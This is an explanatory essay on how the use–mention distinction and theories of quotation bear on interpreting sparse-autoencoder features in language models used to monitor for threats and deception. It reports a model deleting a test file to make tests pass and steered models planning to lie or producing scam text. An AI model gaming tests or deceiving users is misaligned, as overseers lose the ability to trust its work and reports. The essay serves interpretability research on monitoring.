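# The Use–Mention Distinction Applied to Interpreting Language Model Features

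## Words used, words mentioned and features with names

The use–mention distinction is the difference between using an expression in the ordinary way and talking about the expression itself. It comes from analytic philosophy and logic, where it helps distinguish words from the things they stand for. It also matters for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers find patterns of activity in language models and name some of them after kinds of wrongdoing, such as deception or scam emails. A pattern named for blackmail could mark a threat the model is making, or only one that the text describes.

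Take the sentence "Pay me or I publish the photos", which can turn up in very different settings:

- A language model with access to a man's email account writes to him: "Pay me or I publish the photos."
- A newspaper reports from court: The defendant wrote, "Pay me or I publish the photos."
- Another paper reports the case indirectly: The defendant told her to pay him or he would publish the photos.
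- A character speaks in a novel: "Pay me or I publish the photos," said the colonel, and poured himself another drink.
- A columnist condemns it: Anyone who writes "Pay me or I publish the photos" belongs in prison.
- Beside these stands a line from a spelling exercise: "Blackmail" has nine letters.

The spelling exercise is the clearest case of mention. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) are "Jim went to Paris", which uses a name to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name to talk about the name itself. Substituting a synonym shows the difference. "Bachelor" has eight letters, but "unmarried man" does not, although they mean the same thing.

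The distinction is harder to define exactly. Quotation marks don't work as a criterion, because writers often omit them ("Bachelor has eight letters") and some theorists hold that a speaker can mention an expression without quoting it. If mentioning a word means using it to refer to itself, mention becomes a kind of use. A phrase can also be used and mentioned at once. When a reporter writes that the defendant called his demand "a fair price", the quoted words give the defendant's wording and also complete the reporter's sentence. Theories of quotation differ on these points, but the rough contrast is clear enough to start from.

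The use–mention distinction is also a little too narrow for blackmail. The indirect report contains no quotation, so the reporter uses every word, in the philosophers' sense, and still threatens nobody. The colonel also uses his words, but inside the story. The spelling exercise mentions a word that the real threat does not contain. Someone who monitors a model wants to know whether anyone means the threat and whether it is the model that does, and asking whether the words are used or mentioned is the simplest version of that question.

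### From activity to features

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called its activity and written here as a vector x. These numbers are hard to interpret one by one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but they interfere little with one another as long as only a few of the things are present at once.

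A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to pull such mixtures apart. It has a dictionary of features, usually many more than there are numbers in x. For each feature the encoder computes

f = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights for that feature, and w·x multiplies each weight by the matching number in x and adds up the results. The number b typically works as a threshold, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of directions, one direction d for each feature, plus a constant c:

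x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which studied Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, used the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by the length of its direction. The penalty keeps most features at zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that if the penalty were removed, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values at each token.

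In a made-up example of the arithmetic, the model's activity has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: blackmail, with direction (1, 0); court proceedings, with direction (0, 1); and cookery, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, every b is −0.5, c is zero and λ is 0.1. The activity is (3, 0.4) on the threat in the email and (3, 2) on the same words in the court report.

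| | Threat in the email | Threat in the court report |
|---|---|---|
| Activity x | (3, 0.4) | (3, 2) |
| Blackmail | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Court proceedings | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so 0 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Cookery | −2.12 − 0.5 = −2.62, so 0 | −3.4 − 0.5 = −3.9, so 0 |
| Rebuilt activity x̂ | (2.5, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Squared error | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Penalty | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The blackmail feature has the value 2.5 in both columns, so someone who looked at it alone could not tell the email from the court report. The activity as a whole does differ, including in the value of the court feature. A different dictionary might have had one feature for threats made and another for threats reported. The loss has no term for blackmail or quotation, so the error and the penalty determine which of these dictionaries is learned.

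Real dictionaries are much bigger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the activity reconstructed from them explained at least 65% of the variance in the original. The dictionaries still left a good deal out. For instance, the model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. So even if a search finds no feature for threats that the model itself makes, the model may still distinguish those threats from others.

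### How features get their names

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. There are too many to name by hand, so researchers have another language model name most of them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a version for autoencoder features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they take 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the activating tokens and their activation strengths, and ask a second model for a short description. A scoring model must then use the description to identify which passages in a new set activate the feature. The researchers estimate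 that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the passages that activate a feature most strongly are concise and fit those passages well, but fail to cover the rest of the feature's range. Labels written from passages spread evenly over the range can become too broad to be informative. Using only the strongest passages is still common. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, gave GPT-5 the 15 responses that activated each feature most.

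Other recent procedures are more careful. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the labelling model a random sample alongside the strongest passages, asks it to consider the "discourse situation" as well as the topic, and lets it abstain. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), AI agents propose competing labels and test them on controlled prompts, which gives better labels than a single attempt.

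A 32-token window is about two dozen English words. If a court reporter quotes someone at length and the threat comes at the end of the quotation, the labelling model may be shown the threat without the court context. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. Labels also don't specify the range of text over which they hold. Karne (2026) tested this across languages in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* and found that features labelled for their content missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English, which the labels did not indicate. Similarly, a label like "blackmail" does not specify whether it also holds for quotation and fiction.

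Templeton and colleagues labelled a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet "Scam emails". The passages that activate it most strongly include the opening of a scam letter, a chat in which somebody says a message looks spammy and quotes part of it, and a complaint about a person who keeps sending emails about millions of dollars. The letter seems to be posted under the name of a forum user, who was probably quoting or parodying it. It is hard to find a passage among them that is clearly a real attempt at a scam. The label fits all of these passages and would fit a real scam equally well.

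Some public dictionaries also contain entries for quotation itself. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists features labelled "Direct quotations and dialogue in the text" and "Quotations and speech indicators". If those labels are right, one feature may represent that somebody is quoting and another may represent the threat, as in the made-up case above.

### Probes and steering

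Researchers who build a probe choose the property first. They collect examples with and without it and train a classifier to detect the property from the model's activity. The simplest probes are linear, which means they multiply x by a list of weights and check whether the result passes a threshold. One quick way to get the weights is to subtract the activity on an example without the property from the activity on an example with it.

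The direction found by subtraction depends heavily on the examples chosen. In the made-up case, subtracting the court report from the email gives (3, 0.4) − (3, 2) = (0, −1.6). The blackmail part cancels, leaving a direction that points away from courtrooms. A recipe with the activity (−1.2, −1.6) would score higher along it than the threat does. If the researchers had subtracted the recipe from the email instead, the direction would have kept the blackmail part, but a threat quoted in court would have scored even higher than the actual threat. Templeton and colleagues built a few probes by subtraction, using the same examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the passages that activated them most, but they did not conclude that probes are useless in general.

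Steering means raising or lowering a direction while the model runs and watching how the output changes. Researchers clamp a feature when they fix it at a chosen value. Clamping the made-up blackmail feature at 5 instead of 2.5 adds 2.5 times its direction and moves the email's activity from (3, 0.4) to (5.5, 0.4). When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping the scam email feature could make Claude write a scam email, which its safety training would ordinarily prevent. When a feature for secrecy was clamped at five times its maximum, Claude's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user.

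Bricken and colleagues ask for results like these as part of an interpretation, which should cover both when a feature is active and what it does downstream, and the two should agree. But setting a feature to five or ten times its observed maximum puts it far outside the range it reaches on ordinary text. The scam feature can evidently help to produce a scam, but that doesn't show it was doing so when somebody in a chat called a message spammy.

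### What an active feature could mean

Suppose, then, that a feature labelled "blackmail" is active while a model drafts an email. The label could fit several kinds of feature. A feature that is active in all six settings would establish only that blackmail has come up, while one that is active only when the model is making a threat would be almost an alarm. The feature might instead respond to threats however a writer presents them, but not to the spelling exercise. It might respond to the word "blackmail", and so miss the real threat, which never contains it. Or it might respond in all six settings, but more strongly to a real threat.

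When Templeton and colleagues published their features for lying, manipulation and power-seeking, they warned of a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". Similarly, a model needs to know about blackmail to summarise a court report on it, and steering might bring out its capacity for blackmail, but neither means that it has threatened anyone. The researchers also gave a benign reason why a feature for harmful AI might be active, which is that the model is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. The text used to train their autoencoders contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, so the passages behind the feature labels could not show Claude lying to a user.

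Developers now use named features to draw conclusions about particular actions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, describes a task in which the model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file. A feature "related to self-aware rule breaking" was active as it did so. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic's researchers take active features for concealment and strategic manipulation as a sign that earlier versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive. In the later card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate awareness that certain reckless or destructive actions are transgressive.

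The model did go against its instructions when it deleted the file, so the label describes the episode well enough. But the instruction to leave the test files alone was also in the model's context, so a feature for rule breaking as a topic would presumably have been active then too.

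## How quotation and reported speech work

Whether a blackmail feature ought to be active on a threat that a newspaper quotes depends partly on what quotation does to the words inside it. Philosophers of language have argued about that for roughly a century. They usually begin by separating several kinds of quotation, and the blackmail case can supply an example of each:

- Pure quotation is about an expression and reports nobody's speech: "Blackmail" has nine letters.
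- Direct quotation gives a speaker's words: The defendant wrote, "Pay me or I publish the photos."
- Indirect quotation gives what the speaker said in the reporter's words: The defendant told her that he would publish the photos unless she paid.
- Mixed quotation is an indirect report that borrows some of the speaker's wording: The defendant told her that he would "publish the photos" unless she paid.
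- Scare quotes hold a word at a distance: The defendant's "offer" expired at noon.
- Open quotation puts words on show without making them the subject or object of a sentence: "Pay me or I publish the photos"! Who writes such a thing?

Open quotation overlaps with other kinds on the list. Recanati (2001), in *Open Quotation*, contrasts it with closed quotation, in which the quoted words serve as a noun and refer to a piece of language, as "Blackmail" does in the sentence about its letters. Mixed quotation and scare quotes count as open because the words inside them keep their ordinary grammatical role. De Brabanter (2007), in *Uttering sentences made up of words and gestures*, distinguishes mixed from direct quotation by removing the quotation. The mixed report of the threat still reads well without its quotation marks, but the direct report doesn't, because in "The defendant wrote, pay me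 or I publish the photos", "I" would refer to the reporter rather than the defendant.

A theory of quotation must also explain how mixed, indirect and direct quotation are related. In *Varieties of Quotation*, Cappelen and Lepore imagine one person using mixed quotation to say that, according to Alice, life "is difficult to understand". A second replies, in indirect quotation, that Alice said that death is difficult to understand. A third insists, in direct quotation, that her exact words were "Life is not difficult to understand". Both disagree with the first speaker. Mixed quotation must therefore have something in common with both direct and indirect quotation, and a theory built for only one kind won't explain these disagreements.

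### Swapping synonyms

Philosophers call a position in a sentence opaque if swapping in another expression for the same thing can turn a true sentence false. The quoted word in "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is in an opaque position, because replacing it with "unmarried man" makes the sentence false. The same swap in "The defendant is a bachelor" doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

Direct quotation can also require the exact words. Ludwig and Ray (2018), in *Unity in the Variety of Quotation*, give the example of a woman who said "Gorse is common in Scotland" and did not say "Furze is common in Scotland", although gorse and furze are the same plant. An indirect report could use either word, but indirect reports don't allow every such swap. If Peter said that Lori met Cary Grant, a reporter can only sometimes write that, according to Peter, she met Archie Leach, Grant's original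 name. So a failed swap doesn't prove that anyone has mentioned a word.

Replacing words inside quotation marks without making the report false does not prove that nobody has been quoted. English Bibles put quotation marks around the words of Jesus, who spoke Aramaic, and the Gospel of Mark had already translated those words into Greek. Ludwig and Ray separate a strict form of direct quotation, which requires the speaker's own words, from a looser form that allows translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar cases for mixed quotation. A writer can report that Kant said concepts without intuition "are empty", and add that his words were "sind leer". Reporters also remove ums and grammatical slips. In Italian, if a writer replaces a masculine noun outside the quotation marks with a feminine one, an adjective inside them has to change from "carini" to "carine", even though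 the original speaker never said "carine".

### What quotation marks do

One explanation of opacity treats a whole quotation as a name, with no more internal structure than a single word. Quine and Tarski both described this view, although scholars dispute whether either of them held it. Quine compared replacing a name inside quotation marks to replacing "cat" inside "cattle", where the letters appear but the animal has nothing to do with the word's meaning. On this view, "Blackmail", including its quotation marks, is a name for a word, and the crime contributes nothing to that name's meaning.

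People have to learn names one at a time, but they understand quotations they have never seen before, which is a problem for the view that quotations are names. Anyone who reads that "❦" is not a letter in any language knows which symbol the writer means. Defenders of the view have found some names that behave more like quotations. A visitor to New York can work out which street "East 6th Street" names without having learned it separately, and "buzz" sounds like the thing it names. These examples help explain new quotations, but they don't explain mixed ones. If the quotation in the mixed report were only a name, the report would have the same ungrammatical structure as "The defendant told her that he would Manhattan unless she paid". A variant that treats quotations as descriptions, spelled out word by word or letter by letter, has the same problem.

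Donald Davidson's demonstrative theory, from 1979, moves the quoted words out of the sentence altogether. The quotation marks work like a pointing finger, and "'Bachelor' has eight letters" becomes:

Bachelor. The expression of which that is a token has eight letters.

A token here is a particular occurrence of a word, such as one patch of ink. Substitution fails because putting a different word between the quotation marks changes what they point at. People can point at anything, so they can quote anything, including symbols that belong to no language.

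Cappelen and Lepore extend the idea to reported speech. They replace Davidson's talk of expressions with a relation between tokens, and on their analysis the mixed report of the threat comes out as:

∃u (Says(defendant, u) & SS(u, that) & ST(u, these)). He would publish the photos unless she paid.

According to the formula, the defendant produced an utterance u that says the same thing as *that* and is made of the same words as *these*. "That" points to the whole sentence after the formula, and "these" only to "publish the photos". A direct report needs only the condition about words, and an indirect report only the condition about what the defendant said. The mixed report needs both, so it can conflict with either of the others.

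Davidson's critics reply that pointing is too vague, because a printed word is an example of many things at once, including a word, a typeface and a string of letters. Cappelen and Lepore use the same-words relation to settle which of these matters, but they don't say what that relation consists in, so the difficulty remains. A more damaging objection is that people often quote without any marks to do the pointing. Defenders answer that the marks are present in the underlying structure of the sentence, or that the listener supplies them.

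The disquotational theory does without the pointing. Its rule fits on one line:

For any expression φ, the result of putting φ in quotation marks refers to φ.

Ludwig and Ray hold that anyone who grasps this rule knows all there is to know about pure quotation. The rule explains why synonyms can't replace each other there, since changing the quoted expression changes what the quotation refers to. Mixed quotation is harder to explain. If "publish the photos" in quotation marks only refers to three words, the report of the threat is missing a verb. Ludwig and Ray respond that quotation marks have several related meanings, and they give mixed reports their own truth conditions, which rely partly on the one-line rule. This handles the cases correctly, but the theory is not quite as simple as it looked.

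Corey Washington and Paul Saka start from the speaker instead. They see quotation as basically a special way of using a word to present the word itself, with written quotation marks mainly serving to signal this use. Philosophers call this the identity theory or the use theory. It easily explains quotation in speech, where nobody pronounces the marks, but it seems to allow too much. Saka lets a quotation refer to more or less anything associated with the expression, except what the expression ordinarily stands for. If everybody in some setting associated money with love, "'Money' plays a central role in many people's lives" should be a way of talking about love there, and it isn't. Washington's version also has trouble with mixed quotation, because a phrase that refers to itself can't also serve as the verb of the report.

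### Words used and mentioned at once

A mixed report can't always be split into one statement of what was said and another of the words used. Split this way, the report of the defendant's threat would say that he told her he would publish the photos unless she paid, and that he used the words "publish the photos". Cappelen and Lepore have a good counterexample. Nicola, who has got a word wrong, says that Alice is a philtosopher. A reporter can write that Nicola said that Alice is a "philtosopher". If the report were split, its first statement would be "Nicola said that Alice is a philtosopher", in which the reporter uses a word that doesn't exist. Splitting a report also repeats the words, once to report what was said and once to quote them, so it doesn't explain how a single occurrence does both.

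Pronouns make the puzzle harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a newspaper report in which Alan Greenspan says that his agreement with the labour secretary, Robert Reich, has proved "quite a surprise to both of us". If the reporter were just using those words, "us" would include the reporter, but readers easily understand it to mean Greenspan and Reich. The quoted words contribute their meaning to the sentence from the standpoint of the person who first said them. This also counts against the once-popular view that quotation marks in a mixed report only suggest the original wording and don't affect the literal meaning. On that view, the sentence about Greenspan would be literally false.

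*Uses of Mention*, a 1999 Harvard dissertation, examines the five theories then available, including the description theory, and concludes that only a recent version of the demonstrative theory can account for expressions that are used and mentioned at once. It also rejects the more general assumption that mentioning an expression takes it out of ordinary use. García-Carpintero calls cases of simultaneous use and mention "double-duty" quotation, and argues that they fit a demonstrative theory he had developed without them in mind. The dissertation's conclusion now looks too narrow, since Ludwig and Ray have a disquotational account of the same cases. But the demonstrative theory still explains them most naturally, because a speaker can point at words while also using them. The name theory, at least in its plain form, has no explanation for these cases.

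### Mention without quotation marks, and marks without mention

People introduce themselves by saying "My name is Donald" without marking "Donald" as a quotation, although the name is the word and not the man. Saka counts "Cats is a noun" as true and grammatical without quotation marks around "Cats". In print, italics or indentation often replace quotation marks. People quoted each other long before quotation marks took on their modern form and function. Ludwig and Ray note that this happened only in the second half of the eighteenth century, as printers experimented with ways to set off dialogue in novels.

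De Brabanter (2023) argues that this evidence rules out any theory on which quotation requires marks, even hidden ones. The alternative is to think of quotation as a kind of showing. De Brabanter's earlier paper gives the example of a customer in a clothes shop who says that she hasn't seen "the … woman" today and pulls a frighteningly grumpy face in place of the adjective. Quoting somebody works in much the same way, except that the performance consists of words. The speaker may also mean to show something other than the words. For example, someone who quotes Keith as saying that it's all "a pile of roobish" may be showing Keith's accent or his bad manners.

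Quotation marks are also used for emphasis rather than quotation. Ludwig and Ray give the examples of signs that advertise "fresh" seafood or warn that a lane may be "slippery". A feature that responded to quotation marks would therefore be a poor guide to mention. It would miss the name mentioned without quotation marks in "My name is Donald", and it would activate on the seafood sign.

### Irony as an echo

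Some remarks present another person's thought without quoting any words. Suppose a friend promises to be ready at five, turns up at seven and hears "You're so punctual!" Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that the speaker is echoing a thought and showing that she rejects it. The traditional explanation is that she says one thing and means the opposite. Sperber and Wilson based their account on the philosophers' use–mention distinction, as the reference entry *Echoic Use* explains. The standard examples of that distinction mention words, but an ironist mentions a thought or a meaning.

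An ironic speaker can echo a thought that nobody has expressed. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, allow echoes of imagined thoughts, of general norms and of things that everyone wants. Mary, caught in a downpour, says "It's lovely weather" and echoes the universal wish for good weather. This helps to explain why people use ironic praise to blame much more often than they use ironic blame to praise, since there is always a norm or a hope to echo when things go badly. Saying "John was certainly knocked out early" of a tennis player who has reached the semi-final works only if somebody had expected or wanted him to lose. It is hard to see why that expectation or wish should matter if irony were just meaning the opposite of what one says.

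Critics complained that an echo with such a vague source could be found almost anywhere. Sperber and Wilson reply that listeners look for an echo only when it would give the remark a point. If Peter asks for the salt and Mary later asks for it in the same words, she wants the salt and isn't echoing him. Some of their own cases stretch the idea, though. A mother looks at her child's filthy room and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean". This is awkward for the traditional account because she means every word and so isn't conveying the opposite. But she doesn't reject the thought she expresses either, so Sperber and Wilson have to say that she echoes the idea that her remark suits the occasion.

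The main rival account is that an ironic speaker pretends to make a statement and expects the audience to see through the pretence. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that people have sometimes thought the two accounts indistinguishable. Both hold that the speaker of "You're so punctual!" does not mean the praise. But the words have their ordinary meanings and are not in quotation marks, so a feature for praise might well be active on them. Irony also has no sharp boundaries. Mark Antony sounds a little more ironic each time he repeats that Brutus is an honourable man.

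### What to expect of a feature

Theories of quotation are about sentences, so their implications for neural network features have to be inferred. Suppose a feature labelled "threats" is active on the direct quotation in the court report. Cappelen and Lepore hold that quoted words are "semantically inert" in pure and direct quotation. The words keep their meanings, but those meanings add nothing to the meaning of the reporter's sentence. If that is right, and the feature is supposed to track the sentence's meaning, its activity looks like an error. If the quoted words are still in use, the activity is expected. They are clearly in use in the mixed report, because "publish the photos" serves as the sentence's verb phrase. The reporter uses every word of the indirect report, so activity there would not be an error under any of these theories.

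The charge of error is weaker than it sounds, even for direct quotation. Calling the meaning of quoted words inert means that it doesn't affect whether the reporter's sentence is true, but readers still need to understand the words. Ludwig and Ray describe quotations in which a writer refers to some words and also intends the reader to understand them, although their meaning is inert in this sense. Dialogue in novels is like this, which is why translators translate it. A language model has to predict how a text continues, and a court report that has just quoted a threat is more likely to mention the police next than photography. The meaning of the threat would therefore help the model predict the text, even if it is inert.

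Activity on the spelling exercise is more plausibly an error, since the number of letters in "blackmail" doesn't depend on what blackmail is. But that also depends on how the exercise is written. Most language models process text from left to right, so if the exercise reads "Blackmail has nine letters", without quotation marks, nothing at the first word shows that this is a spelling exercise, and activity there would be reasonable.

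The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about where use ends and mention begins, which theories are on offer, and which examples a theory has to explain. One survey lists four main theories and another lists ten. New ways of sorting quotations still appear, such as Oishi (2025), which classifies them by the acts that people perform in quoting. Defining mention as using an expression to refer to itself also fails for the sentence "The first seven words in this sentence contain thirty-two letters". The opening phrase refers to itself by describing itself in the ordinary way, and nobody would say that the writer had quoted it. Because these disagreements make it harder to say what counts as an error, researchers who report that a feature distinguishes use from mention need to say which cases they tried, including whether they tried mixed reports and unmarked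 mentions.

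## What a feature would need to encode

"He blackmailed her" uses the word "blackmail", but whoever writes it blackmails nobody. An email that blackmails someone usually doesn't contain the word. So a feature that perfectly separated used words from mentioned ones would wrongly flag the sentence and miss the email. A person monitoring a model needs to distinguish text that represents a wrong from text whose writer endorses or commits one.

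Researchers who sort online posts by use and mention have had to broaden "mention" for this reason. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies replies to hateful or false posts. It starts with a standard definition, on which a mentioned word refers to some property of the word itself, and then adds "attributed language", words that a writer attributes to someone else. In one of its examples of mention, the writer says that the claim that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate. A philosopher would say that the writer uses every word of that sentence, but it counts as a mention here only because the writer rejects the claim.

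Gligorić and colleagues also distinguish mention from committed belief, because people often phrase harmful language as a question or a hint. Someone who posts "Isn't the vaccine just gene therapy?" hasn't asserted anything but may still be spreading the claim. So it isn't enough to ask whether a writer asserts something harmful.

### Content and force

Philosophers call what a sentence says its content, and what a speaker does with that content its force. On the usual view, "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" share the same content but differ in force. John Searle wrote the general pattern as F(p), where F is the force and p is the content. The idea goes back to Gottlob Frege. *Some Frege Passages* includes his remark that an assertoric sentence usually binds together "the thought expressed and the assertion of its truth". Frege's logical notation has a separate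 sign for the assertion.

Peter Geach supplied the best-known argument for the separation in 1965. It applies to the blackmail case like this:

If she doesn't pay, he will publish the photos.
She doesn't pay.
So he will publish the photos.

Someone who accepts the second line asserts that she doesn't pay, but someone who accepts only the first does not. Yet "she doesn't pay" must have the same content in both lines, or the argument would depend on using the words in two senses, so asserting the content can't be part of it.

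"And" doesn't have this effect. Schmitz and Mras, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on force and content, point out that anyone who says "It rained and the streets got wet" has asserted both halves. "Or" is like "if". As Hanks notes in *On cancellation*, a person who asserts that one thing or another is the case doesn't assert the first. The blackmailer's sentence, which contains an "or", asserts only that he will publish the photos unless she pays, and the threat lies in the whole sentence. A feature that activated only on a commitment to "I publish the photos" would therefore not activate, even on the email.

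J. L. Austin extended the study of force from assertions to everything else people do in speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) sets out his three levels: a person utters words with a meaning, does something in uttering them, such as threatening, and may affect the hearer by doing so, such as by frightening her. Only the second level is force. A threat quoted in a newspaper may also frighten a reader, so the reader's fear doesn't prove that the newspaper has threatened anyone.

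The words of a sentence rarely settle its force, the act a speaker performs in saying it. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, observes that "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or a remark about the scenery. "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, an order or a threat. Grammar helps only a little. For example, "who is on the phone" is not a question in "John wonders who is on the phone".

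A special sign for sincerity wouldn't solve the problem either. Donald Davidson objected that "every joker, storyteller, and actor" would start using Frege's assertion sign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, R. M. Hare replied that a society could have a convention under which certain words always count as performing a certain act, even on stage. Mitchell Green answers that no convention can make it true that a speaker intends to assert something. Davidson's point seems right at least for written text, since "I am completely serious" is as easy to put in a novel as in an email. A feature for commitment would therefore have to draw on the setting as well as the sentence.

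Reporting verbs are also an unreliable sign that the speaker isn't asserting what follows. Someone who says "He claims that it is sunny" is free to disagree, but someone who says "I claim that it is sunny" is not. If the second speaker knows that it is raining, she is lying, even if she says that she was only describing herself as making a claim. The verb is the same in both sentences, so a feature would also need to encode who is making the claim.

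Austin distinguished two ways for an act of speech to go wrong. In a misfire, the speaker fails to perform the act, like a passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship and tries to name it without the authority to do so. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act insincerely, like someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to. Austin also thought that a speaker hasn't warned someone unless that person heard and understood the warning. By that standard, a blackmail email that a filter stops may be only an attempted threat. A monitor should still catch the email, so the useful feature is one that encodes the attempt to threaten.

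### Adding force or cancelling it

In Frege's view, content is neutral and a speaker adds force to it. Schmitz and Mras call this a "plus account". Peter Hanks defends a "minus account", in which saying that something is so already commits the speaker, and certain settings cancel the commitment. Quotation, report, denial, irony and fiction, all called "frames" here, can change who is committed to a content.

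Ghalbi (2023), in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, sets out Hanks's argument against neutral content. Suppose somebody describes something as green when it isn't. Her act is then false, and so incorrect, which means that she made a mistake. But nobody can be mistaken about whether a thing is green without taking a position on it, so she wasn't neutral. Hanks compares describing things to sorting them into groups, which Ghalbi illustrates with a pile of coloured pencils. Putting a pencil in the green bundle can be right or wrong, but a person who stays neutral by leaving it where it is hasn't done any sorting that could be right or wrong.

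Hanks must then explain how an actor can say that Clinton is eloquent without asserting it. He answers that the actor does exactly what Obama does when he asserts it, except that the stage cancels the usual consequences. Hanks writes the asserted sentence with a sign for predication and puts a ~ in front for the actor's version. Stokke (2016), in a review of Hanks's book *Propositional Content*, asks why Obama's version shouldn't get a + instead. If ordinary assertion also needs a mark, Hanks is left with the neutral content he rejected. Hanks replies, following Michael Dummett, that nothing the actor does can turn his lines into assertions unless he steps out of the play. Stokke accepts this but doubts it shows that the actor is doing anything extra.

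Indrek Reiland objects that cancelling must either destroy the predication, so that nothing true or false remains, or leave a neutral predication of the kind Hanks calls incoherent. Hanks now concedes that the word "cancellation" is misleading, because the frame removes nothing. Schmitz, in *Questions, content and the varieties of force*, prefers to say that acts such as questioning contain committed acts and suspend the commitment.

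The plus account suggests that a model could have a "commit" feature c, which is 1 when the writer stands behind a content and 0 otherwise. The minus account suggests a "cancel" feature k, which is 1 inside a frame and 0 outside. If writers stand behind everything they don't frame, then k = 1 − c and a network could compute the same things from either feature, which is Stokke's objection in arithmetic form.

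In practice, the two designs would still differ in how likely a dictionary is to learn them and in the mistakes they make. The sparsity penalty discourages active features, so if most text is in the writer's own voice, a dictionary would probably learn k, which is usually off, rather than a commit feature. If a model failed to recognise some unusual frame, k would stay at 0 and a quoted threat would look like a real one. A commit feature that needed positive evidence of sincerity would be more likely to miss a real threat.

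There may also be more than one cancel feature. In *Varieties of Cancellation*, Hanks argues that it is easy to explain why a particular frame cancels commitment, but a mistake to look for one explanation for all of them. François Recanati disagrees, and thinks speakers in these frames simulate the act they would otherwise perform. If Hanks is right, a researcher might find separate features for fiction, conditionals and quotation, but no general cancel feature. Hanks argues that Frege needs cancellation too. Frege held that the form of a declarative sentence contains assertion, so something about "if" must prevent the clauses of a conditional from being asserted.

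### Asserting, endorsing and doing

Asserting that a wrong took place, endorsing it, and doing it are different acts. A reporter who writes "The defendant blackmailed her" asserts that a wrong took place without approving of it or doing it. A columnist who writes that blackmail is a fair way to collect a debt endorses the wrong without blackmailing anyone. A model that sends a blackmail email does the wrong without asserting or endorsing anything about blackmail. A person who wrote such an email might even despise blackmailers. So a feature for approval of blackmail could be completely inactive while a model was blackmailing someone.

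A feature for lying would have to combine what the speaker asserts with what the speaker believes, so a feature for false statements would not be enough. A person who says that the meeting is on Tuesday may be right, mistaken or lying, and the sentence is the same each time. It is a lie only if the speaker doesn't believe it. Austin classed lies as abuses, which means that a lie is still an assertion.

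Blackmail is easier in this respect, because a blackmail feature could work without encoding whether the writer meant to carry out the threat. Searle and Daniel Vanderveken listed sincerity among the seven components of force. An assertion expresses a belief, and a promise expresses an intention. A threat presumably expresses an intention too, but a blackmailer who has lost the photos and is bluffing has still made a threat.

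Commitment also comes in degrees. Someone who asserts something is obliged to answer "How do you know?", while someone who conjectures it needs only some reason, and someone who guesses needs none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on speech acts explains force in terms of such obligations, which a speaker has to take on openly. If a brain scan showed that a person was trying to tell you that it will rain tomorrow, they would not ordinarily have asserted anything yet. Similarly, even if models can assert things, which is disputed, a feature that is active before a model has written a word could at most be evidence of what the model is about to do.

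### Harms that survive quotation

Some harms don't depend on commitment, and slurs are the most studied example. Anderson and Lepore argued in 2013 that a slur can offend even when someone quotes it merely to explain what kind of word it is. Lepore and Cappelen had already held that quoted words are semantically inert. If so, a quoted slur can't offend people because of its meaning. Anderson and Lepore concluded that slurs offend because they are prohibited words.

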